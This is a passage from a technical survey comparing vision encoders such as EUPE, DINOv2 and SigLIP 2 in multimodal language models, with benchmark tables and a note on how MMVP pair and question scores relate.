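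Yang and colleagues' comparison includes EUPE, a family of small distilled encoders, but not RADIO or MoVE-KD. The table compares EUPE's ViT-B version with other encoders of that size.

| Encoder | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | SmolLM2 | TextVQA with Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUPE ViT-B | 41.5 | 34.6 | 35.7 | 11.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 41.3 | 34.0 | 32.1 | 10.7 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 224 pixels | 47.8 | 46.6 | 38.9 | 27.0 |

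EUPE did slightly better than DINOv2 and clearly worse than SigLIP 2, and it could hardly read text. Distillation therefore does not automatically produce an encoder with the strengths of both. A larger student with other teachers might do much better, so these results are a poor basis for judging RADIO. To settle the question, a study would need to compare a student with a fusion of its own teachers, using the same language model and training data.

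### What released models use

Several developers who once combined encoders have gone back to one. Cambrian-S, the successor to Cambrian-1, uses SigLIP 2 in place of four encoders. Eagle 2.5 uses a single SigLIP-type encoder, although earlier Eagle models combined up to five. Qwen3-VL uses a further-trained SigLIP 2 and passes features from several of its layers to the language model. Using several layers fits CoME-VL's results, in which SigLIP 2's earlier layers seemed to supply much of the same spatial information as DINOv3. CoME-VL and MoCHA still include a self-supervised encoder, but they are research models built to study fusion.

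These choices are weak evidence about what DINOv2 contributes. Cambrian-S and Eagle 2.5 are designed for video, where a second encoder has to process every frame, so a small gain in accuracy may not justify the extra computation. The developers changed the language model and the training data at the same time. With enough data, continued training may teach an encoder what a frozen CLIP lacked, but teams with small budgets cannot do this.

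Scores on MMVP are even harder to compare across models, because some researchers count pairs and others count single questions. Let $a$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly and $p$ the share of pairs in which both answers are right. Then

$$2a - 1 \;\le\; p \;\le\; a$$

The lower limit applies when every pair has at least one right answer, and the upper limit applies when the answers in each pair are both right or both wrong. Fan and colleagues do not say whether they counted pairs or questions, but all of their more than 30 MMVP scores correspond to a whole number of pairs out of 150. If they had counted questions, about half of the scores would not correspond to a whole number of pairs.

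On MMVP, SigLIP 2 at 384 pixels got 49.3% of question pairs right. In the LaVer experiments, SigLIP 2 with a 7-billion-parameter language model scored 69.0% before LaVer's own training was added, but that is the share of individual questions it got right, which could correspond to anything from 38% to 69% of pairs. Eagle-X4, which has four encoders, got 71.0% of questions right, or 42% to 71% of pairs. The three models might therefore be equally good on MMVP, even though the first score looks about 20 points lower than the other two.

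Single encoders now get many more pairs right than the first fused models did. The interleaved LLaVA-1.5 got 47 pairs right, and Cambrian-1's concatenation of four encoders got 49. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, SigLIP 2 alone got 74. It also scored 70.7 and 69.0 on the two halves of CV-Bench, where the four-encoder model had scored 58.5 and 60.4. But DINOv2 alone got 71 pairs right under the same training, up from about 20 (13.4%) in the original LLaVA. Both models used the same type of encoder, so most of that rise must come from the newer language model and the larger set of instruction data.
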